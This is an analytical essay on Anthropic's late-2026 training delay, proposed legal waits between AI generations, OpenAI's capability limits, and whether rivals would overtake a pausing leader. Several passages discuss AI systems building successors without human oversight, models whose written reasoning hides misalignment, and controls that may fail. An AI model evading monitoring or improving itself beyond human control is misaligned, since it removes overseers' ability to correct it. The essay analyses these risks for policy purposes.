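### What six weeks costs

Amodei put the training delay at a minimum of six weeks and called it "very substantial". He explained that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over Anthropic's nearest American rival, and would let that rival pass it if the lead were only one month.

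The delay probably sets Anthropic back by less than six weeks. Anthropic has delayed one training run, and its researchers can still improve existing models in later stages of training and look for better methods for the January run. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, which is a loose estimate, six weeks of research would make the same computers about 13% more effective. The resulting model would be stronger, which would make up for part of the lost time.

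In recent months Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running finished models efficiently) to alignment, security and safeguards. It is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior leaders in capabilities research. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the earlier transfers have no end date. Open-ended transfers could easily slow Anthropic for longer than the six-week delay does, though nobody outside the company can measure the effect.

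### Fourteen days against sixty to ninety

For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable, though staff can use it immediately for alignment and cybersecurity. Amodei calls this wait an experiment and a small first step, and says Anthropic may lengthen it. He suggests that the law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend it substantially.

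He thinks of recursive self-improvement as a range. At the near end, Anthropic has for years used AI to speed up the arithmetic on its chips and to write code that filters data, which worries nobody. He calls the far end full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor with no human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI may be capable of that in the near future and that no company should do it. A compulsory wait would set a limit somewhere between the two.

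A wait limits how many generations can follow one another in a year. Suppose each model could build the next in 30 days, or later on in five, and that nothing useful happens during the wait:

| Wait | Generations a year at 30 days each | At 5 days each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 73 |
| 14 days | 8 | 19 |
| 60 days | 4 | 6 |
| 90 days | 3 | 4 |

A two-week wait prevents what Amodei calls the tightest loop, where a model starts improving its successor as soon as its own training ends. Anthropic could not go through several generations in one month while its staff were still testing the first. But a two-week wait could still allow 19 generations in a year, far too many for people to study. The longer wait keeps the number below ten however fast the models become, which is much closer to a real speed limit.

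In practice a wait costs less than its full length, because the previous model can carry on with the research. If the old model makes research *a* times as fast as people alone and the new one would make it *b* times as fast, a wait of *w* days sets the company back by

w × (1 − a / b) days.

With a = 2 and b = 3, the setback is about five days for a 14-day wait and 30 days for a 90-day one. If the new model is a huge leap, say b = 20, the setbacks rise to about 13 and 81 days. So the rule causes a small setback when progress is gradual and a large one when it is sudden, which is when people most need the time.

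The longer wait would also help outside examiners. METR needed eleven weeks that autumn to study the pace of Anthropic's research. Testing one model takes less time, but two weeks leaves outsiders little chance to find a problem, have Anthropic look into it and settle what to do.

Both versions depend on distinguishing capabilities research from safety research. Some training, such as practice at reasoning about open-ended problems, serves both. Anthropic itself will classify such work during the trial, and it has an obvious interest in the result.

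### What the time is for

Amodei wrote that the training delay was mainly to improve the security of the next model's weights and the quality of its alignment.

InfoQ reports that Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters and begun to require that its most sensitive frontier models be trained and run only there. It plans to strengthen the clusters before the next model's training begins, and to move more of its research into similar environments so that algorithmic secrets are harder to steal. It is also replacing outside software with its own where it can, and Claude is speeding up that work. Anthropic says it has repaired over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems, and Parekh notes that its models found many of them. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the flaws were, but many of them must have existed while Anthropic was training earlier frontier models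 on those systems.

On alignment, the company is cleaning up its reinforcement learning environments and pre-training data. It has also begun to require a safety review of any important algorithmic advance before using it to train a model, to check whether the advance would harm alignment or make the model harder to monitor. The review could matter a good deal because models' written reasoning has become less informative with each recent generation, and a company can't easily restore it once it has trained a model to reason without writing out its steps.

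Most of this work has to come before pre-training, so it makes sense to delay this stage in particular. Anthropic can't filter data after a model has learned from it, or protect weights after they have been stolen. The delay helps staff much less with scheming because the model they need to study doesn't exist yet, which is why Plan C puts its pause after training.

Six weeks is also too short for the larger tasks. Defences against a determined state take years to build, and Anthropic describes its clusters as an early stage of a bigger programme. The delay makes most sense as time to finish work already under way.

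### Who checks, and what would end it

Anthropic has embedded evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture and given them access like that of employees. It plans to add evaluators with other expertise. The embedded evaluators can see whether the company has delayed the run and moved the staff. In earlier pauses, the public had to rely on the companies' own statements.

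Amodei wrote that Anthropic will extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", which leaves Anthropic to judge its own progress. He set no published standard for that judgment in the sentence, and nothing in the accounts of the evaluators' role suggests that they can order an extension. In September he had wanted third parties to confirm that companies were taking adequate time, so by his own definition the evaluators should at least be able to disagree in public.

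The stated condition concerns safety and does not mention competitors, whereas the company's written promise to delay applies only while it has a significant lead. No one can know whether Anthropic would keep to the stated condition if a rival released a much better model in December. Johnson read the essay as suggesting that Anthropic won't stand by while competitors pass it, and that the delay was partly a nudge to them.

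### The answer from Altman and Brockman

A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to build AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes. Downes (2026), in a piece of the same title, quotes the first of their two principles as "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

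The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The reason for them is that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, OpenAI wrote that it would sooner give up on superintelligence altogether than let people lose control of their future to it, and it thinks every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

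Such limits need a common measure, and OpenAI's candidate is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The logarithm of perplexity is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each fragment of text that came next, so a lower figure is better. Pachocki had published OpenAI's internal figures on 22 November: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and under 0.8 for later models. If those are natural logarithms, 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the right fragment. At 0.76, or 47%, OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems one after another. The measure is simple, and companies could use it to compare models on the same text, but it covers only pre-training, and a developer can make a model far more capable in later stages.

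Pachocki suggested that when models reach an agreed figure, companies should promise not to go further until safety work passes a milestone, such as monitoring that works better than reading a model's reasoning. He also expects AI to help find fundamental advances in pre-training methods, perhaps as early as 2027, and warned that these could suddenly speed up progress well before AI can build its successors alone. If he's right, a company that delays one run while its AIs keep searching for better methods may be delaying the less dangerous activity.

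Amodei would limit how quickly one model leads to the next, whereas Altman and Brockman would limit how far models get ahead of people. The two ideas are compatible, but Amodei paired his with a delay at his own company, while the OpenAI proposal is for shared standards. Downes dismissed it as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh on the second principle, which could stop a company, although nobody has set the thresholds so far.

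### Self-interest and the share offering

Five days after the September essay, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) had argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* against relying on Amodei's sincerity. He believed that Amodei had a conscience and meant what he wrote, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He thought that every proposal in the plan happened to benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise any that got in its way.

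The sale went ahead on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest offering on record. Eleven days later Amodei announced the delay, and the shares, which had dipped below their $83 offering price the week before, closed 15.9% higher at $106.45. The rise suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to hurt Anthropic's prospects much, and some may have welcomed a lower risk of accidents or of harsh regulation. But one day's trading is weak evidence, and Nolan notes that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated that weekend.

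The timing doesn't quite fit the simplest version of the charge, because the announcement came after the sale and could not have raised the price Anthropic received. The announcement also went a little beyond the prospectus, in which the company had told investors it would not slow the frontier by itself. But the September essay came before the sale, and it may have helped a company that markets itself as trustworthy.

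Karpf's better argument concerns the evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and Karpf replied that those supervisors have power only because the government requires them and can impose fines. He also asked who would pay the new evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and Karpf wrote that evaluators doing similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of the money will eventually apply for those jobs. He compared the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron. He also cited another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

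Only part of this has proved true. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, and its November estimate of the company's acceleration was less reassuring than Anthropic's own, though Anthropic decided what to redact. Amodei's November principles partly address Karpf's criticism, since they would make evaluators compulsory and let the government block a model, but they do not solve the problem of pay and the revolving door.

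A law could also help Anthropic by burdening smaller competitors. David Sacks, the former White House official in charge of AI, says that a sample bill Anthropic circulated in Congress defines a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 operations, about 1% of what today's strongest models use and a tenth of California's threshold. He adds that the count includes later training, so a startup that adapts a large open model could face the full set of audits and embedded evaluators. Sacks was attacking Amodei's statement in the November essay that Anthropic supports rules that apply wholly or disproportionately to frontier companies. If Sacks describes the bill correctly, its threshold is too low for that aim, and Anthropic could fix the mismatch by raising it.

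### Too little

Many safety-minded critics think the measures are real but tiny. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that states should stay free to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable. He objects to Anthropic's strategy of racing to superintelligence so that it can lead a race to better safety practices. Rivals follow it in both races, which is a bad trade-off if the best practices are, as he thinks, "still woefully inadequate". Amodei also accepts that a company can set an example from second place. Mowshowitz thinks the strategy is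 justified only if careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small, so Amodei has to believe they can. Amodei does believe this. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds and holds that the size of the risk depends on what developers do. The two therefore disagree mainly about how hard alignment is, which a six-week delay won't settle.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond Anthropic's control. Six 14-day waits would then delay that point by 84 days, less than three months, on the generous assumption that nothing advances during the waits. The proposed legal wait would delay it by 360 to 540 days, or about 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei thinks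 could greatly reduce the risk. On these numbers, Anthropic's voluntary wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one its chief executive considers a reasonable starting point for everyone.

Häggström thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delay, whatever its rivals do. Amodei's argument that one careless company can undo everyone else's caution explains why he wants a law, but not why Anthropic can't wait 60 days in the meantime. The likelier reason is that Anthropic would fall behind its competitors. Waiting 60 days for each of two generations could set it back by as much as four months, which Amodei estimates is roughly the whole distance between the leading American companies.

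## Whether rivals would overtake a leader that stopped

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 paper on recursive self-improvement, gave the company's reasons for not pausing alone. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation that the world lacks. They accepted that one company could pause immediately. A joint pause would be much harder, because several well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop on the same terms and check that the others had stopped. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly carried on could take the lead. If such checks existed, Favaro and Clark expect that Anthropic would slow down or pause along with the other developers at or near the frontier.

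When Amodei called for a slower pace that September, Jason Hiner of The Deep View quoted the front-runner sentence back at him. Amodei had asked every company to slow down, so he wasn't contradicting the paper. But his six-week delay in November was a small unilateral stop, so by then Anthropic evidently thought a company could achieve something by acting alone.

Favaro and Clark's objection is strong if rivals are close behind and if a pause does nothing except change the order of the companies.

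### How far ahead the leaders are

Testers usually measure how many months a follower is behind by finding when a leader first released a model as good as the follower's best. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with an index from Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. On 3 December the leading public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

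This kind of gap widens every day until the follower releases something new. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and it had fallen another 29 days behind by 3 December, although its performance had not declined.

Epoch AI makes similar comparisons with its own index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI researcher Barry, looks only at hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on tests with public questions to scores on tests with secret questions.

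| Who is behind | Gap to the best closed or American models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 6 months | Raschka |
| Best open-weight models, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight model, hacking only | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
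| Open models on public tests | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open models on private tests | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

Training on public questions probably explains part of the difference between the last two rows. A developer can do this deliberately or by accident, and it makes the model look better than it is. The private figures may be a little too high, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose bugs can lower the models' scores.

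No single benchmark can track the gap between leading developers and their rivals for long, because tests become too easy. The research firm SemiAnalysis therefore set the best result of each period to 100. On that scale, Meta's open model Llama 2 scored 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. An open model called Mixtral later seemed to be closing in on GPT-4, until OpenAI's next models moved ahead again. By December 2024, China's DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier, scored 95.5.

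A company that wants to burn its lead cares most about its nearest rival, which for Anthropic is another American developer. Independent testers often rank these companies but seldom estimate the gap between them in months. In the spring, Epoch AI's hacking tests put Mythos Preview about four months ahead of GPT-5.5. A rough figure for the autumn comes from a Korean news report by 송 (2026) on Kimi's price and speed. At the end of October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53. If Kimi was about two months behind Anthropic's public models, Astra was at least that far behind. But a two-point difference may be noise, the two indices differ, and any such estimate goes out of date with the next release.

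In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous writer who follows Anthropic closely, thinks the company plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, pause there to burn its lead on alignment, and then finish the job. CA23 expects that lead to be under one month. This is only a forecast, but if it is right, keeping even a small reserve would leave Anthropic almost no time to pause.

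Anthropic's present measures spend less than their length suggests. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

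These are medians with wide uncertainty. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. In the forecasting model, the six-week delay in pre-training has an effect of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

If Anthropic's lead really is under a month, a 14-day wait that it alone kept up could use up nearly all of that lead by the time AI can do most office work. If only Anthropic waited 60 to 90 days, it would lose more than the largest lead anyone now attributes to it over its American rivals. This helps explain why Amodei wants the longer wait required by law.

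### Models the public cannot see

All these comparisons use released models. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Epoch AI infers that the published frontier is behind the real one because closed developers finish models well before releasing them. Open-weight developers tend to publish soon after training, so the real gap is probably larger than the one measured on public models.

In March 2026, for example, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview. It did not announce the model until April, after a leak had revealed that it existed, and never put it on general sale. Anyone who judged the company by its products in March would have judged it by Claude Opus 4.6. Raschka's chart has the same limitation, since it counts only models the public can use and leaves out the restricted Mythos series.

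Comparing the public models of two closed developers can overstate or understate the leader's lead. Suppose company A's public model is one month ahead of company B's, but A releases its models one month after finishing them and B releases its models after three. B's best internal model is then a month ahead of A's, even though public rankings put A ahead.

A leader has to decide how long to pause without knowing what its rivals have in their labs. If it thinks its lead is equally likely to be one, three or five months, a two-month pause has a one in three chance of putting it behind. It can't rely on the news to learn how large its lead is, because a rival that is close has good reasons to stay quiet, and a company that waits until it is sure will never pause. METR has assessors at both Anthropic and OpenAI and might be able to tell whether either has badly misjudged the other's progress,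 but both companies would have to let it compare them.

### How a lead gets lost

A thief who copied the leader's weights would close the gap immediately. Nobody has publicly documented such a theft from a frontier developer. The closest case is the reported unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through an outside vendor, and the intruder apparently used the model without copying it. A pause would make a theft more damaging. A stolen model is out of date within months if the leader keeps training, but during a pause the leader would have nothing better than the thief, who could keep training.

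Rivals already train on the leader's outputs. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models, and that American firms help by supplying data that Chinese developers train on. The finding supports policies the chairmen want, including penalties for illicit extraction and an American open-weight alternative, but it is consistent with the short lags between American releases and comparable Chinese models. Distillation brings a model close to the one it learns from but seldom past it, so a rival that relied on distillation alone would nearly catch up with a stopped leader without overtaking it.

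Published methods have helped whole companies advance. Google researchers published the Transformer, a neural network design, in 2017. Google's competitors built their businesses on it, and Favaro and Clark note that all current frontier models use it. Kimi K3.1 Pro combines it with another published idea, the mixture of experts, in which only part of a very large network works on each piece of text. Companies now keep far more to themselves, which is why Anthropic redacted much of METR's report. But a leader that pauses for safety will want to publish what it learns, and some of that, such as ways to make AIs reason better about hard problems, would also help rivals build stronger models.

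A long pause could drive out researchers who want to build the next model, and rivals would hire them and learn the leader's methods. Anthropic is the clearest case of departing staff taking methods with them. Its founders included the people who led OpenAI's work on GPT-3, and three years after leaving they released a model that was by some measures better than anything OpenAI sold. A pause could also keep people who would otherwise leave in protest. Freedman thought OpenAI's August pause had done that, and Coxon left Anthropic because it was going too fast.

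Money and computing power matter more the longer a pause lasts. A company that stops training can keep selling its current models, and it mostly needs its chips to run them and to do safety experiments. One participant in the online debate guessed that such a company would have at most six to 12 months before customers moved to something better. That looks too long, since public rivals are two or three months behind. Others pointed to xAI, which has lost many of its founders and leases computing power to competitors, including Anthropic. Chips that a company can't use well may end up training another company's models, and a paused leader that gave up capacity might have trouble getting it back.

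Investors haven't yet punished anyone for slowing down, but a delay worth a few days, like Anthropic's in November, gives them little to fear.

### A short lead in fast times

One reply to the objection that rivals would overtake a paused leader is that each month of lead is worth more than it used to be. If rivals stay three months behind while everyone speeds up, those three months contain more progress, and the leader can use them to do safety research with much stronger AIs.

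There is some evidence that a lead of a given length now represents more progress than it used to. The four-month gap that Epoch AI measured in the first half of 2026 was equal to eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. If METR is right that Anthropic has been improving its models twice as fast as before, Kimi's 93-day gap is equivalent to about six months at the old pace.

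The lags have not clearly shrunk as progress has sped up. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind at its launch in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind, Kimi K3 95 days and Ergo 175 days. Four models from four companies are too few to establish a trend.

Rivals might catch up with a leader that stopped sooner than the current gap suggests, because AI could speed up their work. A gap that would take a rival six months to close at its old pace would take only three if AI doubled its speed. Rivals will get such AI partly by building it and partly by buying it, since the leading companies sell their models to one another's engineers and to everybody else.

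Faster progress also does little to speed up the parts of a pause that depend on people, so a company with three months gets about as many attempts at repair as it would have had in 2024. The reply is a good argument for pausing late, when each month brings more research, but it doesn't lengthen a lead that is too short for the work.

### Rivals that advance by copying

Greenblatt and Larsen's point about followers who rely on leaks offers another reply. Such a follower slows down when the leader does. Suppose a share c of its progress comes from copying the leader, and that this source dries up during a pause. A lead of L months then lasts

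L / (1 − c) months.

A leader three months ahead could stop for six months before being overtaken if half of the follower's progress came from copying the leader, and for 30 months if nine-tenths did. If only a fifth did, the leader could stop for about three weeks longer than its three-month lead.

The House committee's finding suggests that the share may be large for Chinese developers. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reports for Tom's Hardware that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation. This also suggests a large share, because a crackdown could only have that effect on companies that had gained a good deal from distillation. Still, nobody has measured c, and Moonshot's own engineers clearly contribute something.

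The reply is much weaker for one company than for a country. OpenAI and Google have their own large research programmes, so c is probably small for Anthropic's nearest rivals. If Anthropic stopped, Chinese companies could also copy OpenAI. Followers would run out of new models to learn from only if every developer worth copying slowed down, and even then they could keep learning from models already on sale until they caught up with them. Kimi is 31 points below Fable 5.2 on Raschka's index, and Moonshot could work on closing that gap during any pause in Anthropic's training.

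A leader that stopped training would benefit more from this effect by withholding its strongest models than by continuing to sell them, because rivals can't train on outputs they don't have. Anthropic's restrictions on the Mythos models have this advantage, although Anthropic introduced them to prevent hacking.

If all American companies slowed down together, the lead that mattered would be their lead over China. Epoch AI puts that lead at seven months on average, which would be long enough for a Plan C pause but not much more. Lifland and his colleagues think that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, and would probably require an agreement with China.

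### Two imagined pauses

The remaining reply is that a company may persuade others to stop by giving up something valuable. Someone made this case in an essay posted after the June paper, arguing that Anthropic's reasoning left out most of a pause's effects. The writer proposed that Anthropic stop capabilities work for three months, put everything into safety, let outsiders check this, and ask its competitors to do the same. Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have both said at some point that they would stop if others did, so they would come under heavy pressure to keep their word. Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies might refuse, but the writer doubted that they could catch up much in three months.

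The essay's evidence was the reaction to Mythos Preview. Claudia Plattner, head of Germany's federal office for information security, responded by calling for a German AI safety institute. The writer thought that Anthropic's willingness to hold the model back had alarmed governments more than the hacking results alone would have.

Commenters disagreed about what had worked in that case. Anthropic had pointed to a specific danger that people could understand, found flaws that others could confirm, and given defenders something useful to do. One commenter doubted that politicians would take a company's restraint alone as proof of anything, since they could dismiss it as hype, and gave more weight to big banks telling the US Treasury that the model was a serious matter. A company that paused for fear of losing control of future AI would have no list of repaired flaws to show.

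Two months earlier, on 1 April, another writer had posted a fictional news report about a full pause. In the story, Anthropic stops training new models indefinitely while continuing to sell the old ones, and says only that its safety techniques are not yet adequate. Analysts estimate that it loses $150 billion to $250 billion in value. Some employees start interviewing at OpenAI. Within two days, five governments call for emergency negotiations and China's foreign ministry expresses deep concern, but the other American companies carry on.

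A story in which Anthropic stops was meant to rebut the idea that rivals would simply move ahead and nothing else would change. Readers found the governments' reaction far too quick, and the writer agreed. The writer also put the chance of adequate laws below one in two, even if serious attempts at legislation followed. The sharpest criticism was that nobody in the story learns why Anthropic has stopped. A company that wants powerful people to do something unusual has to show them what alarmed it. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it gave a vague statement that he had not been consistently candid, and he was back within days.

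A reader of the story sketched a version that takes this into account. Anthropic has a two-month lead and discovers that its best model is misaligned, that the model's written reasoning no longer reveals this, and that the company's controls may not hold. Its scaling policy obliges it to delay. It tries the easiest fixes first, then has three older models monitor every copy of the new one, then retrains it on new data. None of this clearly works. After three weeks, 40% of the staff are working on the problem, the company is losing about $2 billion in value a day, and everyone wants to release one of the versions that might be all right.

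With a month of lead left, the chief executive decides to pause indefinitely and to announce it while the company is still ahead. Other developers have privately admitted to similar trouble. After UK AISI and METR review the evidence and Anthropic shows it to its competitors, the chief executive asks Congress to make everyone stop. This is much closer to how Anthropic describes itself. It also suggests that little of a two-month lead would go to the decisive research, since half would be taken up by failed repairs and the other half would be more useful for getting people's attention.

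### Whether rivals and governments would follow

Events since the summer have only weakly tested whether rivals would overtake a leader that stopped. After OpenAI and Anthropic announced pauses, Google DeepMind and Meta did not. When Amodei announced the November delay, OpenAI proposed shared limits within hours but did not delay anything. The pseudonymous critic rahulxyz (2026) pointed out in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* that after everyone had agreed to pace the frontier, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that beat their previous best. The same executives had signed a statement on the risk of extinction in 2023 and, by this account, did nothing afterwards that resembled slowing down.

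The September releases are not conclusive, because the companies had probably finished most of the training before any agreement. OpenAI also had its largest run on hold in August. But no company is known to have stopped because a competitor did.

A pause persuades people mostly because it is expensive. In the April story, observers take the danger seriously because Anthropic has given up a fortune. The real delay cost little, Anthropic's shares rose, and a sceptical rival could conclude that it was good business. Anthropic would also be more likely to lose its place at the front during a pause expensive enough to convince people. No one can tell from a small trial like November's how a large one would go.

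Chinese observers have already looked for a commercial motive. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a commentary on the June paper, notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares only days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Lifland and his colleagues still think a pause could convince China, but they would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing. This fallback makes their plan less risky than one company stopping indefinitely.

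Even if governments were persuaded, a pause would still have to be enforced. An article for the Council on Foreign Relations calls the June proposal an extremely complex process of arms control and argues that the race can't slow down. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, antra, a contributor to Anima Labs, argues that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is useful even in secret, so the temptation to cheat is enormous. Antra thinks that a great deal of computing power is already untracked and that no restriction on training would hold for more than three or four years. This is a serious objection to Plan A's ten years, but three years would be a great success for a company hoping to turn its few months into something longer.

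### When stopping alone would be worth it

The people in this debate often seem to disagree about whether a pause would work when they really disagree about the rivals. Carlsmith's invented figures make this easier to see. Say the chance of catastrophe is 50% if the leader builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if everyone slows down together. Suppose there is one chance in ten of a joint slowdown even if the leader carries on. Its risk is then

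0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 50% = 46%.

If the leader stops alone, it either brings about a joint slowdown, with probability q, or loses to a rival. The risk is q × 10% + (1 − q) × 60%, which is below 46% only if q is above 28%. To lower the risk, the pause would therefore have to nearly triple the chance of a joint slowdown.

The essay's writer thinks the leader is no safer than its rivals. If alignment only takes a sufficiently clever AI, any leader will manage it, since nobody wants to lose control of their own systems. If alignment is too hard for everyone, it makes no difference who fails. If the leader and its rivals each have a 50% chance of success, any q above 10% is enough, and stopping is right if it helps at all. But this leaves out the case where a careful company would succeed and a careless one would fail, which Anthropic's strategy is built on. CA23 thinks that strategy is deeply flawed,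 but still credits Anthropic with models that are less misaligned in everyday ways than OpenAI's.

Some commenters doubted that stopping would raise the chance of a joint slowdown. One thought Anthropic could do more for a global pause by winning customers, hiring the best people and using its standing with governments. This commenter also thought a company can pause unilaterally only once. Another thought a pause would work better later, when more researchers at other companies were worried. That fits the case for a late pause, but it also means waiting until rivals have stronger models.

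A modest suggestion from the same discussions would make the guess about q better informed. Chief executives could privately register that they are not worried enough to stop alone but would discuss stopping together. If two or more did so, they would be put in touch. They could then find out whether the others were willing without giving up any lead.
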